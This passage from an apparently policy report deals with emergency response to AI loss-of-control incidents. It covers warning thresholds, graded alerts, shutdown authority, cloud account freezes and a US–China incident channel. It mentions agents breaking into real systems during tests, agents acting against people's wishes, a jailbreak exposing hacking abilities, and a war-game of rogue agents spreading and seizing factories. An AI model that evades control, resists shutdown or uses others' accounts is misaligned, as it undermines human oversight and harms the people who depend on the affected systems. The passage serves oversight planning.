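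### Proposed thresholds for AI incidents

There is no agreement on when an AI incident becomes an emergency. Somani and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, no consistent approach to escalation in AI developers' safety frameworks, and no consensus on the best warning signs. They recommended that governments and developers agree on criteria for detection, and that developers write and practise escalation protocols.

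*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats. It lists seven signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. It then defines warning levels.

| Level | What observers have seen |
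|---|---|
| 0 | None of the signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more signs in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls and corrections that no longer work, and harm on a large scale |

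In the institute's *Q&A* (2026), the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. This is also a good test for a duty officer, because she can use it to judge how long she can wait before raising an alarm.

The levels themselves would help her less, because they mostly describe how widespread a problem has become, and she is dealing with one agent. Based on what her staff know at 02:10, this is an isolated incident, which is level 2. If the agent turned out to be hiding its tracks and resisting shutdown as well as using other people's accounts, the incident would jump straight to level 4. The levels are also defined as if tests and real use were separate, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face's real systems were taking part in a test.

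*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, grades individual events by how severe they are and how long they persist. Its lowest degree, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but aren't severe and persistent enough to count as loss of control. Both measures are easier to apply afterwards, since nobody knows in the first hour how long an event will last.

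*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. The first two are whether AI was a cause and whether the incident falls within the scheme's scope. The third triggers immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm, if a model has helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, somebody has taken a model's weights, or the developer has lost control. The others cover patterns of related incidents, severity, spread across borders, irreversible harm and near-misses. The possible outcomes are to escalate the case, alert other countries, or discard it.

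The precedent for the third criterion is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues justify such triggers when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when nobody can see both the risk and the resulting harm. A developer whose weights have been stolen can't see what the thief does with them, so if it had to wait for proof of harm, it would probably not learn of the harm until it was publicly reported.

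Researchers tested a set of criteria for escalations and alerts on ten incidents, most of them real. Five qualified for escalation, two for an alert and three for neither. An AI-assisted espionage campaign triggered escalation at once, but an agent that had pursued its own strategy against people's wishes triggered only an alert. The criteria worked worst for harms that build up gradually, such as psychological harm to chatbot users. Those harms are always present somewhere, so a simple trigger would either stay on permanently or never activate. The researchers suggest a trigger based on an abnormal change in the rate of harm, like those banks already use to detect fraud.

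The night staff must also be able to check whether a trigger has been met. Gomez and Machado (2026) point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that nobody can decide under time pressure whether an event infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", one of the tests in the EU's AI Act. The EU's rules for banks use thresholds that staff can measure, such as more than 100,000 clients affected or a duration of more than 24 hours.

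All these proposals describe what kind of event should raise an alarm, but none specifies how likely the event must be before the duty officer raises one. "Loss of developer control" is a clear trigger once she knows that it has happened. If she thinks there is a 9% chance that it has, she can't tell from the criteria whether to raise the alarm.

### Early calls and careful action

The argument for calling early is that waiting leaves fewer options. In Tennessee, fire destroyed the means of sending the warning, and in an AI incident the agent may gain access to the accounts or telephones that responders need. A developer also sees only part of what is happening. An official who hears three weak warnings from three companies in one night may recognise an incident that no single company could have confirmed.

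The argument for restraint is that false alarms can damage credibility and that responding to an alarm can itself do harm. In Sonoma County, California, in 2017, officials sent no phone alerts about approaching wildfires because they feared that people outside the danger zone would also evacuate and block the roads. Two dozen people died, so the decision looks terrible now, but traffic on an evacuation route is a real danger. Shutting down a cloud region to stop an AI agent could likewise disrupt hospitals that have nothing to do with the agent. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC, 2025) advises that officials may have to weigh warning fatigue against the consequences of missed alerts.

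The case for speed is strongest when calling a few professionals who can check their own records, while the case for restraint is strongest for shutdowns and public alerts. A developer can follow both by calling early, asking for little, and saying how confident it is.

Sonoma County later improved its emergency alerts without becoming more reluctant to send them. It expanded its emergency office from five people to 20, assigned one of them to alert the public, and wrote message templates in advance. In the 2020 fire season it sent 59 alerts, among the most of any county, and nobody there died in that year's two major fires. Those fires moved more slowly through populated areas than the worst fires of 2017, so the alerts don't fully explain the absence of deaths.

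### Graded alerts for the invented case

The developer and the providers could agree on four grades beforehand.

| Grade | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Query | One alarm from one monitor | Staff save the logs and ask colleagues whether a planned job explains it |
| Warning | Nobody has explained the alarm within five minutes | The duty officer calls CISA and asks the providers to freeze the named accounts for an hour |
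| Emergency | A source with different data, such as a provider's records, confirms the activity | The providers suspend the accounts for a day, and other developers search their logs |
| General emergency | The agent is active beyond the named accounts, or lives are in danger | Officials consider wider shutdowns and a public alert |

A query becomes a warning automatically unless somebody can explain the alarm. The alarm at 02:10 would become a warning at 02:15 if nobody could explain it. Somebody has to decide to stop the call, whereas in Kerr County nothing happened until an official woke up and decided to act.

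The query stage has to remove most of the false alarms. Suppose staff can correctly explain 99% of them within five minutes and never dismiss a real incident. About 14 of the 1,410 false alarms in the earlier calculation would then lead to a call, as would the three real incidents. About one call in six would be genuine, which is somewhat worse than the record of tornado warnings but probably good enough for a one-hour freeze. It is optimistic to assume that staff never dismiss a real incident, so someone else should review a sample of the dismissed alarms the next morning.

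Reports of weapons assistance or stolen weights should skip the query stage, because there may be no second chance to act. Staff would still say how sure they were.

### A ready-made retraction

At 04:00 a colleague tells the duty officer that the agent was running an approved test. The officer needs two prepared messages. The first can go out within a minute, on her signature alone: "We now doubt warning 0017. Take no new steps for 15 minutes. Keep the accounts frozen." She needs very little certainty to send it. Without the time limit, an intruder who forged this message could halt the response indefinitely.

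The second message withdraws the warning and reopens the accounts. Like any all-clear, it needs two signatures and a call-back. Before signing, the officers should find the test's written approval and check that its account numbers match, since the colleague could be mistaken or impersonated. The text might read: "Warning 0017, sent at 02:24, was wrong. The activity was an approved test. Reopen the two accounts listed below. Keep the logs. Tell everyone you passed the warning to."

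Both messages should go to everyone who received the warning, by the same routes, so a colleague should start a list of recipients when the first call is made.

The company should also promise not to punish an officer for a false warning that followed the rules. Hawaii's agency later fired the officer who sent its false alert, and his lawyer called him a scapegoat. Steven Kuhr, a former head of emergency management for New York State, told ProPublica that colleagues had lost their jobs for raising alarms about disasters that fizzled. A duty officer who knows such stories may wait for a third monitor before sending a warning.

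Drills need their own safeguards. AP's *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills* reported that, after the false alert, the FCC advised agencies not to use the words "this is not a drill" in practice messages. The developer should sign practice requests with a separate test key that the providers' live systems reject, so that a mistake during a drill can't close a real account. Each drill should also end with a retraction, which Hawaii's checklist lacked.

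## Who may declare an emergency and order action?

The duty officer can warn CISA and ask two cloud providers to freeze accounts, but she can't order anyone outside her own company to do anything. If the incident grows until part of a cloud has to go dark, somebody needs the right to order that. It helps to separate four powers:

- raising an alarm about a possible danger
- declaring an emergency, which usually unlocks money and special legal powers
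- ordering a company or an operator to act
- ending the emergency and reversing the orders

No one person should have the power to raise an alarm, declare an emergency, order action and end the emergency. Almost anyone should be able to raise an alarm, since a mistaken one does little harm. Fewer people should be able to order action, because a mistaken order can close a hospital. An official who has declared an emergency may also be slow to admit that it is over.

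### Who holds these powers now

| | Raise an alarm | Declare an emergency | Order a company to act | End the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anyone, but usually the developer | The president, or a governor within a state | Nobody clearly | Whoever declared it, or Congress, subject to the president's veto |
| European Union | The developer, or a panel of scientists | Member states, each under its own law | The European Commission, for general-purpose models | Member states |
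| United Kingdom | Anyone | Ministers | Ministers, through emergency regulations | Ministers or Parliament, or the passage of 30 days |
| China | Companies, to the internet regulator | The national legislature's standing committee or the State Council; local governments for lesser emergencies | The internet regulator and other authorities | The body that declared it |

The US government has only weak powers to order companies to act in an AI emergency. The president can declare a national emergency, and the Homeland Security secretary can declare a "significant incident" in cyberspace, which lets CISA coordinate the response and draw on a special fund for up to 120 days. Neither declaration gives the government a general power to make an AI developer or cloud provider shut down a system. An old communications law lets the president close wire networks during a war or the threat of one, but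 nobody has tested whether it covers data centres.

Congress has given the electricity grid much clearer rules, which have no equivalent for cloud providers. Once the president identifies a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order utilities to take emergency measures without notice or a hearing. Each order expires after 15 days unless the secretary renews it, and a utility doesn't face penalties if obeying an order means breaking other electricity rules.

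The EU has the powers of a product regulator. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The Commission can then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. But the Commission would normally evaluate the model and talk to the developer first, which takes much longer than one night.

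British ministers have the broadest written power of the three. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 they can make emergency regulations with the force of an Act of Parliament if serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security is imminent and existing law isn't enough. A single senior minister can sign them if the usual route through the King would cause serious delay. The regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. In the Act's first two decades no government used this power, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so a minister who used it to close a data centre would have no precedent.

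Chinese authorities can order a company to act without declaring an emergency, and the State Council can approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular region. Outsiders have a harder time telling which official would make the decision at night, or how a company could contest it.

### Ninety minutes in June

The US government has already stopped an AI model without an emergency law. In June 2026, Amazon told officials about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that could expose the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable 5. The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and a related model, Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

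The legal instrument was a Commerce Department letter requiring export licences for both models, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The US had never before applied export controls directly to a model's weights. Anthropic took the models offline entirely, presumably because it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones in the time it had.

The order came quickly, but the rest of the process was mostly improvised. Amazon took its concerns to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, because he was already involved in the banks' plans to use Mythos. A small security firm with the same evidence would probably not have thought to call the Treasury, or have got through if it had. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, told Axios the process felt "very ad hoc". An export licence requirement also has no expiry date, so it lasts until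 officials choose to lift it.

The government officially ruled out compulsory licensing in June 2026. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June set up a voluntary framework under which developers work with federal agencies on security assessments. By October, however, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system. The administration still had not published the framework, so it was unclear which models it covered.

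### RAND's simulated security council

Even with clear legal powers, top officials might not know what to order. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency" at RAND. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the most senior security officials below the president, and had to recommend a response.

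In the first half, participants learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were reported worldwide. Nobody could tell them who was responsible. The second half was set a week later. Uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems around the world, and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

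Participants disagreed most about who was responsible, because each answer called for a different response. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly do both, but some steps made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. An emergency law should therefore let officials take these steps before they know who is responsible.

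In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down infected machines but thought the government was poorly equipped to do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk or what else would stop working as a result. They were also unsure how to coordinate with the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. With nothing better available, they turned to Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which gives little help in deciding what to shut down first.

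Officials also lacked information. Most AI expertise is in private companies, and they would depend on the owners of the affected networks to tell them what the agents were doing. Participants in one run pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the usual means of delivering orders would be unreliable.

Fear of further attacks made participants favour more aggressive and disruptive measures. Real officials would probably feel the same pressure, which is a reason to limit in advance what they can order. In two runs, participants also disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Those opposed thought this would wreck equipment that the response needed.

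The evidence has limits. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials, and one run had only one official among its 12 participants. The players advised an imaginary president, so none of them had to reach a real cloud provider by phone at night and persuade it to comply.

### What California has proposed

California's reporting law, SB 53, doesn't give anyone the power to stop a model. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September 2026, is also in force, but on this subject it only commissioned advice from state officials on whether a compulsory "kill switch" for the most advanced models, regularly checked by an independent body, would be technically feasible and effective.

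The advice, which came two months later, was to let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to require companies to develop verified plans for containing their models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Legislators can't introduce bills based on these recommendations until they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

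The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a report by the news site CalMatters published in Lost Coast Outpost. This restriction is sensible because the developer usually knows best how to stop its own model. But an official who calls at 02:30 and gets no answer can't tell whether the company has refused. The law should count silence as refusal after a fixed time, perhaps 30 minutes.

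### The bills in Congress

Several bills would give a federal official the power that is missing today. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, proposed in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut them down. The Homeland Security secretary could order developers to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The power would cover only certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Consultation among three officials would be quick by government standards, provided all three can be reached.

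The later bills would put the power in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a new regulator in the department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive.

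| Measure | Who could stop a model | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Nobody | Law |
| Executive Order N-9-26 (California) | Nobody | In force |
| California's November recommendations | The state, if the company refuses to act | Advice, not yet a bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security secretary | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | The commerce secretary | Discussion draft |
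| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Bill |

Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt models almost immediately after the law passed, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to take effect. The secretary could therefore issue these orders well before the evaluators who are supposed to supply the evidence had started work.

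*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes an emergency power over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The sponsors call the power "targeted" and promise due process. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI blog post for risk managers, objects that this phrase and California's "emergency" are matters of judgement, so whoever holds the power will have to interpret them under pressure. The objection is fair, but a list of exact triggers would probably miss the next unfamiliar incident. Congress could list a few measurable triggers that justify an order at once and require a second official's agreement for anything else.

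State and federal orders could also conflict, because none of the three later bills would override stronger state laws. If California and the Commerce Department both ordered a shutdown, a federal all-clear would not end the state's order. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes an earlier draft that would have avoided this by overriding state AI laws, but that draft would also have left nobody to act if the federal government was slow to respond.

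### Blocking training

It can be too late to stop a model after its release. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described political institutions as slow and called for a government power to block dangerous deployments. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed that the government should also be able to block risky training.

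The summer's intrusions support the wider power because they happened during tests, so a ban on release would not have stopped them. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggested to Axios that someone should assess each company's most capable models regularly, say every quarter, whether or not they are for sale. Decisions about training can usually wait for the next assessment, but the response to an agent that has already reached other people's servers can't, and stopping the next training run would not remove the agent.

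Amodei's proposals invite suspicion because a large developer can afford tests that a small rival can't. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. That risk is a good reason to keep developers out of decisions to block competitors, but it doesn't make the government's power to block dangerous AI a bad idea.

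### Central command, pre-delegation or shared approval

Governments could arrange an emergency power in three ways. Under central command, one senior official or office gives every order. Pre-delegation authorizes named officers or companies to act under stated conditions without asking again. Under shared approval, two or more people must agree, for example by each adding a signature.

| | Speed | Error | Capture by one person | Loss of contact with the centre |
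|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central command | Slow unless the leader is already awake and briefed | The leader sees reports from everywhere, but one mistake affects everyone | Easy, and the prize is large | Nobody can act |
| Pre-delegation | Minutes | More people can make mistakes, but each can do little harm if their powers are narrow | Easy for one officer's powers, hard for the whole system | Officers carry on |
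| Shared approval | As slow as the last person needed | Least likely, if the approvers use different evidence | Hard | Works only if the approvers can reach one another |

On 11 September 2001 the US government acted in the first two ways within an hour. At 09:42, after hijacked planes had hit the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, Ben Sliney ordered every aircraft over the country to land. He was on his first day in charge of the aviation regulator's command centre, and he did not wait for his superiors' approval. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely.

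On September 11, 2001, the order to shoot down hijacked planes had to come from the top of government. The vice president gave it between 10:10 and 10:15, but the last hijacked plane had crashed at 10:03. The order reached air defence staff at 10:31, and they didn't pass it to the fighter pilots around New York and Washington because they weren't sure how the pilots should act on it. It was still right to reserve that decision for the top of government because a shootdown, unlike an order to land, can't be undone.

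Officials at the centre may also know less than the people on the spot. On 12 March 2011, workers at the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan were pumping seawater into a reactor to cool it. A senior executive at the prime minister's office told the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, to stop because the prime minister had not yet approved. Yoshida quietly told his staff to keep pumping, then announced the order to stop. He was right to continue, but an emergency plan shouldn't rely on a manager being willing to disobey orders.

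Long chains of command fail at night because everyone in them has to answer. Suppose an order has to pass through four people, and each has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes. The chance that all four answer in time is only 41% (0.8⁴), and even then the order may take 40 minutes. If each person has a deputy who is just as likely to answer, the chance rises to 85%. A list of deputies is therefore one of the easiest improvements to central command, provided that people and their deputies aren't likely to be unreachable at the same time.

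Pre-delegation, by contrast, increases the risk that someone will misuse the power to act or lose control of it. If 30 officers at different companies can each order a shutdown, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of misusing that power or losing control of it, the chance that at least one does so in a year is about 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). That risk might be tolerable if a shutdown only freezes two accounts for an hour, but it would be far too high if it closes a data centre.

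Shared approval can survive a loss of contact if the approvers are together. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface. The submarine had no contact with Moscow. By several accounts, its captain wanted to ready a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, talked him out of it. In an AI incident, though, two approvers in one office may see the same falsified screen, so it is better to have one at the developer and one at the provider, even though they may lose contact with each other.

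The best arrangement combines pre-delegated authority, shared approval and central command. Night staff should have pre-delegated authority to take short, reversible steps. A day's suspension or closing a data centre needs shared approval. Central command makes most sense for choices between public interests, such as which region loses its cloud services first, because no company should make them. If the centre can't be reached for a set time, a named deputy elsewhere should take over its powers, and the plan should list what that deputy may do.

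Officers may still hesitate to use their formal authority. Before the August 2003 blackout, which left about 50 million people in North America without power, operators in Ohio did not cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. This was partly because failed alarm software kept them from seeing the danger. The official investigation recommended protecting operators who cut power under approved guidelines from lawsuits and retaliation, and a cloud provider's night operator needs the same protection.

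### Abuse, damage and rivals

The most serious objection to emergency powers is that leaders abuse them. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Members climbed over fences to get in and, about two and a half hours after the declaration, voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn. The safeguard worked because people other than the president had the power to end the emergency and were able to meet that night.

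American law is weaker on this point. Congress can end a national emergency only by passing a resolution that the president may veto, as Donald Trump did in 2019. Otherwise the emergency lasts a year, and the president can renew it without limit. The one over Iran, declared in 1979, was still in force in 2025. An AI shutdown power therefore needs its own expiry date. One official's order might last 24 hours, and a court or an independent panel would have to approve any extension. The government shouldn't be able to restart the 24 hours by reissuing the order.

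Shutdowns also hurt people who depend on the service. California, for example, lets electricity companies cut the power when high winds could bring down lines and start fires. In October 2019 Pacific Gas and Electric cut off more than 700,000 customers in a single shutoff. Its website crashed, and it failed to warn some people who relied on medical equipment. The regulator later penalised it $106 million for how it carried out its shutoffs, not for deciding to cut the power.

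Similar rules could require AI developers to know which hospitals and emergency services use a model, and to warn them where possible. The Bureau of AI advises companies to record how each important AI system can be switched off, how long that takes and what else stops working, and then to test the procedure. Such records would also allow narrower orders. An official could disable one agent's credentials before stopping the whole model, and stop one model before closing the data centre it runs in.

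A shutdown switch is itself a target, because an intruder who gained control of it could turn off thousands of machines at once. Participants in two of RAND's exercises worried that requiring manufacturers to build switches into many connected products could harm security and civil rights. A switch should therefore accept orders for only a limited set of machines at a time, and people on site should be able to turn essential equipment back on manually.

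Competitors might also misuse a shutdown. Amazon, whose warning led to the June order, invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, but also sells its own. There is no sign that Amazon exaggerated the danger, but a less scrupulous company could gain a great deal if a rival's best model went offline for a week. Anyone who asks for a shutdown should have to declare any commercial interest, and someone without one should reproduce the evidence. The accused company should get a chance to reply, even if only in a ten-minute phone call.

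Logs and later review help with all of these problems. Whoever gives an order should record the time, the evidence available and the alternatives considered, and store a copy where neither they nor an intruder can edit it. Independent reviewers should examine every order within, say, 30 days and publish what they can. They should also examine some of the officers' decisions not to act, because otherwise officers will learn that only action gets them into trouble.

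### May the cloud providers act on the developer's word?

At 02:24 the duty officer asks the cloud providers to suspend the two accounts. Before that, she should stop whatever she can inside her own company. If the agent depends on a model that runs on the developer's servers, she can cut off its access without asking anyone outside the company. This may interrupt service to paying customers, so the company has to authorize her in advance.

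The developer can ask a cloud provider to suspend the developer's own account, as any customer can. It has no authority over an account that belongs to somebody else, but large cloud companies' contracts generally let them suspend an account at once if it threatens the security of others. The provider can therefore suspend the account on its own authority and treat the developer's request as evidence of the threat.

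A call from CISA makes the request more credible but doesn't make it an order. If the night operator refuses, nobody can quickly overrule him. The FBI could ask a court for a warrant, but that would probably take hours. The proposed shutdown powers would not obviously help, because their sponsors describe them as powers over models and the companies that develop them, and this developer is already cooperating. Congress could fix this by creating a power like the one for the electricity grid, limited to named accounts and one day at a time.

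Suppose the operator freezes both accounts at 02:30 for an hour. If no second signature arrives by 03:30, the accounts stay frozen and a manager at the provider takes over the decision. The manager can keep them frozen for up to a day if the provider's own records support it, and must record why. If nobody has confirmed the danger by the end of that day, the accounts should reopen under close monitoring unless a court or regulator orders otherwise.

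Only the provider can reverse its own freeze. It should do so when the developer sends a properly confirmed all-clear, or when its own records show that the freeze was a mistake. The account owner also needs a telephone number for appeals, answered by someone other than the operator who imposed the freeze. If the owner is a hospital, the provider might restore access to patient records but keep the account from connecting to other networks.

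If a government agency had ordered the freeze, the provider could not lift it alone. The order should therefore name an official and a deputy who can end it and can be reached at any hour. Otherwise the hospital might have to wait until the agency's office opened on Monday.

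## How should rival governments warn each other?

Suppose the agent had used the two accounts to reach three servers in China before the cloud providers froze the accounts at 02:30. No American official can order those servers offline. Chinese engineers who trace the intrusion to American addresses may take it for an attack by the US government. Washington would have to warn Beijing within an hour or two, and Beijing would need some reason to believe the warning.

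### The agreement of September 2026

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The talks left out American controls on chip exports, because discussing them would probably have made the talks fail. By the end of Xi Jinping's state visit five days later, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel.

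The US and Chinese announcements are nearly identical, but they use different terms for what the channel covers. The White House's text, which Stan (2026) quotes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, has "SI incidents", meaning super intelligence. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has "AI incidents". Neither text defines an incident. The difference in terms could matter in an emergency, because an official might argue that a worm running on a small, freely available model is AI but not super intelligence.

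Officials have since described the purpose in different ways. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke of jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Preventing a misunderstanding requires fast notice of accidents, but preventing misuse requires something closer to police cooperation.

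EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week after Bessent's speech, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what either side should report, or what should happen after an alert. Bessent wants each government to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. That does not cover an agent of unknown origin, like the one Hugging Face faced in July, or a stolen model that someone else is running.

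The next round of the dialogue was due in November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks, but does not mention the channel. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism either. The US government later said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session that month or have settled any of the open questions.

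China and the US held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This was convenient because the trade negotiators already meet regularly. But if the incident channel is also kept within those consultations, a tariff dispute could close it.

### The Washington–Moscow line

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled handing his telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. When Khrushchev decided to withdraw the missiles, he had the news read out on Radio Moscow because that was quicker.

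The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it at the end of August. It carried text between teleprinters rather than the phone calls shown in films. Its designers worried that leaders speaking through interpreters would mishear each other or react to a tone of voice. With text, each side could write in its own language, and the recipient had time to translate the message carefully and consult advisers before replying.

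The main cable for the Washington–Moscow hotline ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. The encryption machines were a Norwegian commercial model, so neither side had to reveal its secret methods. Each government made random key tapes and delivered them to the other through its embassy. Operators sent test messages every hour, often passages from literature.

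The line proved useful in June 1967, when the leaders exchanged about 20 messages during the Six-Day War. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and US carriers sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson told Moscow what the aircraft were for, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for the start of an attack. A warning about a runaway AI agent would likewise be meant to keep a rival government from mistaking the agent's actions for a deliberate attack.

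### Routine notices

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, handle more ordinary messages, such as standard notices about missile tests, inspections and movements of weapons. Under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, they exchanged more than 25,000 notices between 2011 and early 2023, or about six a day. Staff who use the link every day know the forms and quickly notice if it fails.

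Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped sending the treaty's notices, but the communication link that had carried them stayed open. In November 2024, Russia used it to warn the United States about half an hour before firing a new type of ballistic missile at Ukraine. Relations were terrible at the time, but Russia still had an interest in making sure nobody in Washington mistook the missile for a nuclear attack.

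The centres have worked less well for accusations. The two countries agreed in 2013 to use them for cyber incidents too, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used them to complain about Russian interference in the US election. Russia continued to deny any involvement.

A notice can also reach the right ministry but not the people who need it. Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket in January 1995, but the notice didn't reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase before the rocket fell into the sea. A warning about an AI agent would have to travel further, from a ministry to an engineer at a private company.

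### Nuclear accidents

The Soviet Union did not announce the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 until almost three days later, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power plant. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If a release of radiation may cross a border and affect safety there, the country where it began must notify the affected countries "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). That country must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and later the likely cause and the weather.

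The convention gives officials a form to fill in and an agency to call at any hour. It works less well when a government prefers to stay silent. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and no country reported an accident. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that its plant was the source. The levels in most of Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to report.

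Europe had its own radiation detectors, but governments have nothing similar for AI agents. They depend on victims noticing an intrusion and recognising what caused it.

### Calls that nobody answered

According to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, China did not answer American calls on the hotline to Beijing after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. A separate line between the defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, so it can't be used for anything urgent. China left that line unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

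The silence has two likely reasons. Chinese officers are not allowed to speak for the country until the political leadership has decided what to say, so in the first hours they have nothing to tell a caller. Refusing to talk also signals displeasure. In 2023 China's defence ministry said it had declined a call because the United States had not created the right atmosphere. Some Chinese strategists also object that a crisis line makes American patrols near China less risky, and so encourages more of them.

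This last objection applies less to AI incidents. If an American agent were loose on Chinese servers, China would gain from answering the call. Karson and Koh argue that the best protection against bargaining over a channel is for both governments to feel about equally at risk, and they see signs that both do. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

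### Choices for a new channel

The designers of a US–China channel have four main choices to make, and there is a respectable case for each option.

| Choice | Best case for the first option | Best case for the second option |
|---|---|---|
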